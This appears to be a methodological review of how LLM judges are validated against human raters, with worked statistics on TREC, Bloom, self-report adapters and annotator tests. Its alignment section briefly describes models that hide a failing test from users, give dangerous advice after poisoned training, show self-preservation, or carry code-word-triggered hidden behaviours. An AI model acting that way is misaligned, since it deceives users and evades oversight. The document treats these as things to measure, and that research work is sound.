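The rankings agreed much better. The published nDCG@30 scores for the 46 search runs give a tau of about 0.92 between the assessors' ranking and the one from a combination of models, and both rankings put the same two runs first. Among the ten runs that the assessors scored highest, tau falls to 0.51. This is the pattern that Clarke and Dietz found, with newer models and different topics. A team could reasonably use the models' labels to discard weak systems, but shouldn't rely on them to choose between two good ones.

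### What a query's author can settle

The person searching for Hubble's achievements has the final word on whether repairs count, even if a panel of astronomers disagrees. The astronomers would be better judges of whether a page describes a discovery correctly. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable results can sway searchers, so a searcher might well prefer a clear page that is wrong. The person who wrote the query has special authority over what they wanted, but not over whether a result meets a criterion that other people can also apply, such as accuracy.

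When people write down what they want from a search, part of their intention becomes a criterion that others can apply. Under TREC's version of the Hubble topic, documents about only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs are not relevant. Any careful reader can apply that rule, and so can a model. The topic's author is still needed when the description leaves something out or doesn't express what they meant.

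The 2025 track offers some support for dividing the work this way. To score written answers, the organisers listed facts that a good answer should contain and checked which ones each answer included. On the main measure, automated scores agreed best with fully manual ones when assessors edited the list and GPT-4.1 did only the checking, and worst when models did everything. But on a second measure, which counted how many parts of the request an answer covered, using GPT-4.1 for the checking changed the order of the systems more.

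Another 2025 track used a model for all of the grading. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST assessors wrote 50 questions, and the organisers had planned to have them grade language models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers to 37 of the questions, and GPT-5 graded the models' answers against those. This should work well when a question has one correct answer. With a more open question, an answer might satisfy the person who asked it in a way that the reference answer doesn't mention, and GPT-5 would have no reliable way to detect that.

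A researcher who writes a rubric for deception and then grades a model's outputs with it is in a different position from a searcher, because other people should also be able to recognise deception.

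## Alignment research: authors as raters of their own evaluations

Alignment researchers study whether AI models behave as their developers intend. They look for problems such as deception, sabotage and flattery, often by having an LLM judge read thousands of transcripts. To check the judge, they may label a sample of transcripts themselves. In that case, the same few people may have defined the behaviour, written the judge's instructions, built the method under test and supplied the reference labels.

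### How overlap raises agreement

Suppose a researcher is counting how often a coding model deceives its users. In one transcript, the model says it fixed a program but doesn't mention that one test still fails. The researcher counts such omissions as deception. The written definition doesn't mention omissions, but an example in the judge's prompt happens to include one, so the judge counts them too. The researcher and the judge will agree on these transcripts, but an outsider who has only the definition might call many of them honest.

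Revising the judge's prompt strengthens the effect. Researchers usually read some verdicts, find the ones that look wrong and reword the prompt until the judge gets them right, and the author decides what "right" means. Suppose the author would agree with an outside expert on 80% of transcripts, and the judge, after several revisions, agrees with the author on 95%. If the judge's remaining mistakes have nothing to do with the author's differences from the expert, the judge's agreement with the expert on a yes-or-no question is

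$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

or 77%. Labelling new transcripts would show whether the 95% holds beyond the ones used for the revisions. It wouldn't reveal the 77%, because the author would label the new transcripts by the same standard.

A rater's criteria can also change during grading, which Shankar (2024) calls "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance. Shankar's tool, EvalGen, generates several candidate graders, asks the user to grade some outputs, and keeps the candidates that best match the user's grades. This is a sensible way to build a judge that does what its user wants, but if the user's criteria changed partway through, the early and late grades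 reflect different criteria.

An author may also recognise which system produced an output and have a reason to want that system to do well. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, measured how much people's beliefs about a chatbot affect their ratings of it. Each of 162 people used one of six chatbots after reading a page that presented it as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Before using it, those who had read the flattering page rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read the unflattering page rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the quality of the work did not differ significantly. The participants were members of the public rating a chatbot as a whole, not researchers labelling transcripts. But an author has firmer expectations than they did and more to gain,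 such as a published paper or a successful product. An author could favour one system without being dishonest, by habitually giving it the benefit of the doubt on borderline outputs.

Authors also have advantages as raters. They have thought about the definition for longer than anyone else and know how they trained the model. In one study of hidden behaviours, a model had learned to put poison in fish recipes, and went on to give dangerous advice in other conversations about the sea. When researchers asked it about its habits, its answer included "adding a dash of danger to my replies". An outsider could take that for a joke about writing style, but the person who trained the model would recognise it as close to an admission that it gives dangerous advice.

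When a judge agrees with its author more than with outsiders, the author's overlap with the judge may have inflated their agreement, or the outsiders' mistakes may have lowered theirs. The two agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### Bloom's 40 transcripts

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Anthropic tool that writes and runs tests for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. A language model invents scenarios meant to draw out the behaviour, then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to operate. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a transcript that scores 7 or more counts as showing it. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions.

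While building Bloom, its developers repeatedly revised the judge's setup after reading transcripts and finding mistakes. Once they had finalised it, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues finalised the judge before making those 40 labels, so they could not have adjusted it to fit them. But they had shaped the judge using their own reading of earlier transcripts, so the labels mostly test whether it applies their standard. They also acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts on those models' failures. A rival model might have done as well with prompts tuned to its own failures, so the result is weak evidence that Claude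 models are better judges in general.

The sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the 0.86. A standard way to estimate a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ items is to convert it to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here $z$ is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.164, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.97 to 1.62. Converted back, that is a correlation between about 0.75 and 0.92. The formula is slightly too optimistic for rank correlations, and picking the best of 11 judges on the same 40 transcripts probably flatters the winner a little. Even the bottom of the interval is a fairly strong correlation, however.

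A bigger weakness is that the 40 transcripts are spread over 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each. Gupta and colleagues write that trust in Bloom depends on the judge being well calibrated for the behaviour under study, but a judge that was excellent on sabotage and poor on delusions could still reach an overall correlation of 0.86. A single correlation also can't show whether a Claude judge is more lenient towards Claude models than towards their competitors, which matters for a comparison of 16 models from several companies.

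Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently on very low and very high scores, which suits a tool that mostly counts scores above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the few transcripts where one side gave a low score and the other a high one, and found no systematic error. They attributed these disagreements to technical jargon and to different readings of borderline behaviour. But they had built the judge themselves, and outside raters could have measured how much readings of borderline behaviour differ.

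Gupta and colleagues' other check depends less on anyone's labels. They gave models hidden instructions to act out ten odd habits and tested whether Bloom scored these models higher than the same models without the instructions. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and after reading the transcripts they concluded that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This test can catch a judge that misses a behaviour entirely, because the researchers know which model had the instructions. It is less informative about subtle cases, since a model told to behave oddly will probably do so more openly than one that picked up the behaviour by accident.

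### Six raters for one evaluation

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, checked their judges much more thoroughly. They wanted models to describe behaviours acquired through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). One model, for instance, answered in French whenever a prompt contained a certain code word. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because testers wouldn't know the word.

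Kutsyk and Zieliński's tool, SAR, is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model responds. It makes the model more likely to mention its hidden behaviour when someone asks whether it has unusual habits. The main competitor, Introspection Adapters (IA), trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones, while SAR trains a separate adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. They tested both tools on eight versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, seven of them with a planted behaviour, and collected 500 answers per tool from each version.

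They used GPT-5.4 mini as three judges. The first decided whether an answer described the planted behaviour. The second sorted the answers that didn't and identified hallucinations, meaning specific claims about a behaviour the model doesn't have. The third decided whether a correct report was broad ("I give false information") or only repeated an example from the training data. By their verdicts, 59% of IA's answers were hallucinations, compared with 29% of SAR's.

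To validate the judges, Kutsyk and Zieliński recruited six raters: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No rater saw the judge's verdict or which tool had produced an answer. All six worked from the same material, the AI raters in separate sessions, and the researchers fixed the written guidelines before anyone started. These are the judges' kappas with each rater or group:

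| | Does it describe the behaviour? | Is it a hallucination? | Is it broad or narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Volunteers' majority | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Majority of all raters | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| *Answers sampled* | *173* | *97* | *69* |
| *Answers with a volunteers' majority* | *82* | *60* | *9* |

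The judges agreed with the first author more than with anyone else on all three questions. If the first author had been the only rater, as could easily happen in a small project, the paper would have reported agreement of 0.61 on the main question, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that agreement with volunteers was half that.

### Why the volunteers disagreed

The volunteers may have known too little about the task. The two AI raters help to test this, because they had no part in the project and no stake in it. On the main question, the first author and the AI raters had kappas of 0.64 to 0.66 with one another, higher than any of them had with the judge. The AI raters had therefore reached roughly the author's standard from the written material alone. This makes it less likely that the author and the judge shared an unwritten interpretation of the question, and suggests that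 the volunteers understood the guidelines less well or applied them less carefully.

Both AI raters agreed with the first author more than with the judge, which suggests that their agreement with the judge wasn't simply due to all three being language models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same company as the judge, agreed with the judge less than Claude did.

The written instructions could still have given everyone the same assumption. In one example in the judge's prompt, a model tends to give very long answers, and "I have issues with response length" counts as a correct report, although it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. A volunteer might reasonably reject that report. If the raters' guidelines set the same standard, raters who followed them closely would agree with the author, but their agreement wouldn't show that such a vague statement reveals the behaviour.

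The case for the author's expertise is also weaker on the other two questions. The first author agreed with the judge more than Claude Opus 5 did, by 0.05 on the main question, 0.11 on hallucinations and 0.19 on broad versus narrow reports. On the last question, the AI raters were no closer to the judge than the volunteers were. The author and the judge may have shared an understanding that the guidelines didn't fully convey, which could explain this pattern if it mattered more on questions that required more interpretation. The differences and samples are small enough that the pattern could also be due to chance.

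The volunteers' figures are the least certain. They labelled only 100 of the 173 answers to the main question, and Kutsyk and Zieliński dropped 18 of those as ties. Three people can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so at most two volunteers can have voted on each of those 18. Dropping answers on which the volunteers disagreed should have made the remaining 82 easier and, if anything, raised the 0.31. If about half of the verdicts are "yes", the standard error is roughly 0.06 for the author's kappa and 0.10 for the volunteers', so the gap of 0.30 could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.54. The gap is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to rely on. The nine answers on broad versus narrow reports are too few to support any comparison.

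The volunteers may also have received a harder or easier mix of answers than the author did. Kutsyk and Zieliński could check this by recalculating the author's and the AI raters' kappas on only the 82 answers the volunteers rated.

No volunteer labelled 73 of the answers, so the "human majority" for those answers in the pooled labels can only be the first author's label. The paper's headline kappa of 0.53 with human raters therefore depends heavily on one of the people who built the evaluation.

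Those recalculated figures would change my reading, but on the main question the evidence favours expertise, or at least care, over an understanding shared only by the author and the judge.

### From a twofold reduction to 1.3–1.7

Kutsyk and Zieliński then used the raters' labels to correct their results. They had oversampled answers from rare categories, so they reweighted the labels by how common each category really was.

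An answer counts as a hallucination only if one judge finds that it doesn't describe the behaviour and another then labels it a hallucination. The hallucination rate is therefore $r \times H$, where $r$ is the share of answers that fail the first test and $H$ is the share of those that are hallucinations. The correction leaves $r$ alone and replaces $H$ with

$$\hat{H} = \sum_c w_c h_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of the failed answers that the judge put in category $c$, and $h_c$ is the share of raters' votes in that category that called the answer made up.

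For example, suppose half of a tool's answers fail the first test, and the judge labels 60% of these as hallucinations. Raters confirm 85% of those labels, but find that 35% of the other failed answers are also hallucinations. The corrected share of failed answers that are hallucinations is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.65, so the tool's overall hallucination rate rises from 30% to 32.5%.

The corrected rates depend on whose labels go into the formula:

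| Labels | IA | SAR | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 51% |
| All raters | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.67 | 41% |
| AI raters | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 38% |
| Volunteers | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 22% |

SAR hallucinated less in every row, so the direction of the result looks secure, but the size of the reduction is less certain. Kutsyk and Zieliński still describe SAR as roughly halving hallucinations, though they also give the range of 1.3 to 1.7. Describing the reduction as about a fifth to two-fifths would match the raters' judgments better.

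The table has no separate row for the first author, but the other rows suggest what it would contain. With all raters pooled, SAR's rate is 0.35, lower than the AI raters' 0.37 and the volunteers' 0.40. The first author is the only other rater in the pool, so the author's labels must have been more favourable to SAR, unless the volunteers' patchy coverage distorts the pooling. If the author and both AI raters labelled all 97 answers and the volunteers cast around 60 to 120 votes, the author's labels alone would give a ratio of about 2 or more. The first author, the only rater who had helped to build SAR, was apparently also the only one whose labels supported the original twofold claim.

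That may reflect expertise rather than bias, since the author knew the planted behaviours well and may have noticed that a strange-sounding answer was related to one of them. But the author may also have recognised which tool wrote an answer, even with its name hidden. In the published examples, IA's answers begin with phrases like "I will include", while SAR's tend to use "I tend to" or "I can start to", much like the sentences its developers trained it on. Someone who knew those sentences could often have guessed the tool. Having IA's developers label the same answers would be a good way to separate expertise from partiality, since they also know this kind of task but have the opposite stake.

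The correction is also incomplete, because it assumes the first judge's verdicts are correct. Only 64% of that judge's "yes" verdicts matched the human majority. Some of the answers it wrongly accepted may have been hallucinations, and these never reached the judge that counts hallucinations. It is hard to say which tool this helps.

The raters' labels sometimes changed the results more for individual behaviours. For one planted behaviour, rephrasing word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation, raters confirmed the judge's "yes" in only 3 of 29 votes. SAR's corrected rate for this behaviour is still 9%, but most of that comes from two votes for answers the judge had rejected, which the reweighting scaled up. This is very weak evidence for the claim that SAR detects all seven behaviours. The paper's main success measure is also easier to meet than these rates suggest, because it counts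 a question as a success if any of five answers matches. A lenient judge therefore has five chances to credit an answer wrongly, and the correction doesn't extend to that measure.

For a model that had learned to give false answers, the judge counted 420 broad reports from SAR and none from IA. Scaling by the raters' labels lowers SAR's count to between 110 and 150, so SAR still leads. For a model that had learned to bring up German nationalism, the judge counted 37 broad reports from IA and 13 from SAR, but the same scaling gives estimates of about 4 and 11, which puts SAR ahead.

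### Blinded authors, an outsider and colleagues

Three other papers from 2026 used different mixes of insiders and outsiders as raters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained chatbots to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. Three authors rated 150 responses for harmful exploitation without knowing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, studied whether chatbots treat Chilean users differently depending on their names. Four authors and one outsider rated how technical and how helpful 198 answers were, with three people rating each answer. Morabito and colleagues had five volunteers from their own lab check a GPT-5 judge that scored work people had produced with the chatbots. Three of them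 rated 54 pieces of work for each task. They didn't know which model had helped, what its user had read about it or how the judge had scored the work, but they knew the project's general aims.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared the judge and each author with the same reference, the mean of the other two authors. The other two papers compared the judge with the mean of three people but people only with each other, the mismatch that made judges look better in software engineering. If all raters are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation $r$ between pairs of people implies how well one person would match the mean of $k$ others:

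$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

For technicality, $r$ is 0.307 and $k$ is 3, which gives 0.42. The table uses this formula for every row except the first, which shows the published figure. All figures are rank correlations.

| Study | What people rated | Pairs of people | One person with the others' mean | Judge with the people's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Harmful exploitation | – | 0.82 | 0.83 |
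| Abeliuk and colleagues | Technicality | 0.31 | about 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Helpfulness | 0.15 | about 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Matching a target image | 0.39 | about 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Morabito and colleagues | A job application message | 0.28 | about 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Funny acronyms | 0.23 | about 0.32 | 0.16 |

The three blinded authors, who probably discussed the definitions while designing the study, agreed with one another very well. This makes it harder for the judge to match that level of agreement. Using authors as raters therefore doesn't always make a judge look better in a comparison with people, even if it raises the judge's agreement with them. But the judge worked from definitions by the same three authors, so the result can't show whether outsiders would call the same responses harmful.

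The authors' labels still revealed a weakness in the judge, which scored responses as less harmful than the authors did. When users asked for advice about taking up a harmful habit, the judge's mean score was 2.5 out of 5, compared with the authors' 3.3. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this leniency cancels out because their main measure is the difference in scores between responses to easily led users and responses to other users. It cancels only if the judge is equally lenient with both groups. The check can't really test this, because only 8 of the 150 responses were to other users, and those were included because of a bug in the sampling code.

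Of the three groups, only Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether being an author affected the ratings. Pairs of authors had an average correlation of 0.28 on technicality and 0.12 on helpfulness, while pairs that included the outsider had 0.35 and 0.19. Abeliuk and colleagues accurately reported finding no evidence that the authors' involvement had inflated agreement. But each pair shared only about 60 answers, so these differences could be due to chance, and the test could have missed a moderate inflation. The one outsider may also have been an unusually careful rater.

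The test also measures agreement among people, whereas the main worry is that a judge agrees too well with its authors. For each quality, Abeliuk and colleagues reported the judge model that correlated best with the human ratings, so the 0.56 and 0.42 partly result from choosing a judge to fit a panel made up mostly of its authors. The helpfulness ratings were a poor target anyway, because with a correlation of 0.15 between people, only about a third of the variation in the average of three ratings reflects anything the raters had in common.

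The lab volunteers in the study by Morabito and colleagues were closer to outsiders, since they had written neither the rubric nor the paper. They ranged from undergraduates to faculty, and some came from business or statistics. They knew roughly what the project was about, and as colleagues they may have shared the lab's assumptions and wanted the project to succeed. But they rated blind, so to favour the hypothesis they would have had to guess from an acronym what its author had read about the chatbot.

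Against Morabito and colleagues' labels, the judge also did worse on average than a person would. They report average correlations of 0.301 between the judge and the raters and 0.298 between raters, and treat the two as comparable, but one person would score about 0.41 against the same kind of reference as the judge. The judge did better than a person would on images, where there was a target to compare with, and much worse on the other two tasks. Morabito and colleagues call agreement between people the practical ceiling for a judge, but it can't be a ceiling, because the judge scored 0.58 on images, well above the 0.39 between people.

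One of the paper's main findings is that what people had read about a chatbot made no significant difference to the quality of their work. A noisy judge matters here because random scoring errors make a real difference harder to detect. The judge's scores weren't all noise, since they showed that stronger models led to better work. But that effect was about three times as large as the estimated effect of the description, so the judge could detect it and still miss the smaller one.

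Blinding protects against a rater who wants a particular system to win, provided the outputs don't reveal which system produced them. It doesn't help when authors read their own definition in a way that others don't. To address that, a study needs raters who know the subject well but didn't help write the definition, like the chief physicians who checked a medical judge without having written its rubrics. Researchers should also report agreement with these raters separately from agreement with the authors. Abeliuk and colleagues could already do this, since their outside rater rated about 119 answers. Comparing the judge's correlation with that rater to its correlation with each of the four authors would test author bias more directly than the comparison they published.

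## How many people and items a sound reference needs

A researcher who has found raters from outside the project must also decide how many to recruit, how many items to give them and how much agreement is enough. Many of the studies described so far didn't set a threshold for agreement in advance. They calculated a figure, compared it with whatever people had scored, and called it high enough. Several groups have proposed stricter rules, and some of them doubt that an automated judge should replace people.

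### Holding out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. Like the held-out human baseline in software engineering, it scores the judge and a person against the same other raters. For each item, the researchers set one rater aside and count how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as that rater. Whichever matches more of them wins that item, and a tie counts as a win for both.

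For rater $j$, let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^{\text{person}}$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \rho_j^{\text{judge}} \le \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ gives the judge an advantage, because a judge costs much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researchers run a paired t-test for each rater and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

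A judge can count as "beating" a doctor even when the doctor does somewhat better. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a doctor on 10, the doctor does better on 17, and they tie on 73. The judge does at least as well as the doctor on 83% of items, and the doctor does at least as well as the judge on 90%, so the doctor is ahead by 7 points. With a margin of 0.2, the judge still wins comfortably (*t* = −2.5), and it passes if the other doctors' results look similar. With a margin of 0.1, the same data would not be enough for the judge to win.

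Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the margin that the researchers choose. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.3, and nearly every one failed at margins below 0.05. The largest recommended margin is for experts, which makes economic sense because their time costs the most, but experts often rate the material on which a judge's mistakes would do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and say that the justification may include the consequences of mistakes.

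"The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends at least three raters. The test sets aside one rater at a time and checks how well the judge matches the rest, and with two raters the rest would be only one person. Each rater needs to label at least 30 items for the t-test to work properly. In the paper's data, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

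They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. The exception was a set of MT-Bench comparisons rated by three experts. GPT-4o agreed with the expert majority on 68% of items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%, so it would have been good enough by the usual parity argument. But each expert had rated only about 82 items, and each item had only about two ratings. A failure on so little data leaves open whether the judge is an adequate substitute for the experts.

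The results also differed between criteria in the same dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. Mistral-v3's pass on the factual consistency of news summaries looks undeserved, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight.

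The test doesn't address who the raters are. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers who know the task well to serve as raters, so a judge could pass by agreeing with the people who wrote its instructions. Careless raters can also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to always report human–human agreement.

### A version for scattered raters

The original test requires the same people to rate every item. That rules out most crowd work, where each person may rate only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items to estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

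The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the swap lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). When each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95 (47%). The lower figure is safer, since a judge that gets several attempts on the same labels has more chances to pass by luck.

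Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On a dataset about loneliness, three people's ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of the people with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 0.57. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful judge overall, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, so a company that had seen it pass on the others would have had little reason to expect this drop.

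One dataset's images had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but recognising what is in a photograph is very different from judging whether a model has been deceptive.

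In simulations, the test accepted judges that were better than the human raters 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. It accepted worse judges less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are often enough. This conclusion applies to a judge's average performance, not to how well it detects rare, dangerous errors.

A bad judge can still pass if the panel is low-quality. The test permits more loss when the raters disagree more, so a simulated judge that answered at random began to pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. They also found that a judge can pass with the whole pool but fail with some of the raters. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, three of the four judges that passed failed with Latinx raters alone. No version of the test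 can detect a mistake that the judge and the raters share.

### When a rater would accept more than one answer

These tests use each rater's label as given, even when the rater had to choose between two defensible verdicts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this can distort the choice of an LLM judge.

If ten raters must choose one verdict on the earlier refund answer, which leaves out a minor exception, seven might pass it and three fail it, making the majority label "pass". If the shop instead lets them mark every verdict they would accept, four of the seven who passed it might mark both, so seven of the ten would consider "fail" acceptable. A shop that wants to withdraw any answer that most raters could reasonably call wrong should withdraw this one. Switching from the first set of labels to the second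 changes the favoured judge from one that passes the answer to one that fails it.

The shop can't tell from the forced labels which situation it is in, because the result is seven passes and three fails whether none of the seven raters who chose pass had doubts or all of them did.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced labels performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by letting raters mark several labels. In a toxicity example from an earlier version of the paper, which had eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced labels. When several labels could be acceptable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which outputs to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

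These figures are limited because the datasets contained only forced labels, and nobody asked the human raters which other labels they would have accepted. The researchers assumed various probabilities that a person who chose, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and calculated the results for each. They took the range of probabilities from the judges, which they could ask for either a single label or every acceptable one. For the fluency of summaries, the probability ran from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another. If the probability for people is below about 0.2, the best measure based on forced labels worked almost as well as the new method for choosing judges. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how bad the problem could get, and the effect with real raters might be much smaller.

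The easiest remedy is to write better instructions. If the rubric states that an answer with a missing exception fails, or provides a "maybe" option and explains when to use it, raters don't have to settle the question for themselves. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every acceptable label. A researcher who already has a large set of forced labels can collect both forced and multiple labels for about 100 items and use those to adjust the rest, which worked nearly as well in their experiments. Marking several labels probably takes raters longer, but that is a small drawback compared with selecting the wrong judge.

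Even the range of the rating scale can change the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items three times, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so they could give 3.5 out of 5 as well as 7 out of 10. Agreement between the people's average ratings and the models' was still highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Both averages were highly reliable on all three scales, so checking reliability within each group would not have revealed the difference.

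The best scale also varied between benchmarks, and 25 items from each are too few to conclude much about any one of them. These results are a good reason to validate a judge on the scale it will use, and to be suspicious when two studies with different scales report different levels of agreement, but they aren't a strong reason for everyone to adopt 0 to 5.

### Keeping people's ratings in the estimate

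All of this work is meant to make it safer to let the judge grade alone. A researcher who only wants an overall rate doesn't have to do that, and can instead keep the human ratings after validation and use them to correct the judge's estimate. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People rate a random 200 of them and pass 70%. On those same 200, the judge passes 78%, so it is 8 points too generous, and the corrected rate is

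$$0.80 + (0.70 - 0.78) = 0.72$$

or 72%. The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, in either direction. On 24 of the 200 outputs, the judge passed something that people failed, and on 8 it failed something that people passed. The squared standard error has one part for the judge's 10,000 verdicts and another for the correction:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{10{,}000} + \frac{32/200 - 0.08^2}{200} = 0.000016 + 0.000768 = 0.000784$$

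Its square root is 0.028, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.5 points around the estimate of 72%. The 200 human ratings alone would give 70%, plus or minus 6.4 points. The judge's 80% has a margin of less than one point only because that margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

The improvement from 6.4 to 5.5 points is modest. Without a judge, people would have needed to rate about 268 outputs to get the same precision, so the 10,000 automated verdicts saved about 68 human ratings. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human-rated outputs, so running the judge on a million outputs would barely reduce it.

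With a worse judge, the correction can reduce precision. If the judge and the people had disagreed on 44 of the 200 outputs instead of 32, which is still 78% agreement, and the overall difference had stayed at 8 points, the corrected rate would have been slightly less precise than the people's ratings alone.

The researcher can prevent this by using the judge's verdicts to estimate how many outputs people would pass. In the sample, people passed 132 of the 156 outputs that the judge passed (85%) and 8 of the 44 that it failed (18%). Across all 10,000 outputs, the judge passed 80% and failed 20%, so the estimate is 0.80 × 0.846 + 0.20 × 0.182 = 0.713, or 71%, plus or minus 5.1 points. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the same kind of reweighting to their hallucination rates.

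Both corrections require people to rate a random sample of outputs, so they don't work for safety tests in which people rate only the outputs that the judge flagged, as some do. The corrections also apply only to the overall rate, so a shop can't use them to identify which answers to withdraw.

### How much human effort a judge can save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan a study before anyone has rated anything. The researcher first decides how many human reviews, $n^*$, would give enough precision without a judge. If the judge rates $N$ outputs and people review $n$ of them at random, Kim's formula can be rearranged as

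$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1 - R^2}{n} + \frac{R^2}{N}$$

where $R^2$ is the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. In the example above, the correlation is 0.60 and $R^2$ is 0.36. The table shows how many human reviews would match the precision of 200:

| Correlation between judge and people | $R^2$ | Judge rates 400 outputs | Judge rates 2,000 | Judge rates an unlimited number |
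|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 157 | 133 | 128 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column gives the minimum number of human reviews needed, $n^*(1 - R^2)$, however many automated ratings are added. A judge with a correlation of 0.60, which would look respectable in many of the validation studies described earlier, can save at most 36% of the human reviews. Savings become large only when the correlation is very high.

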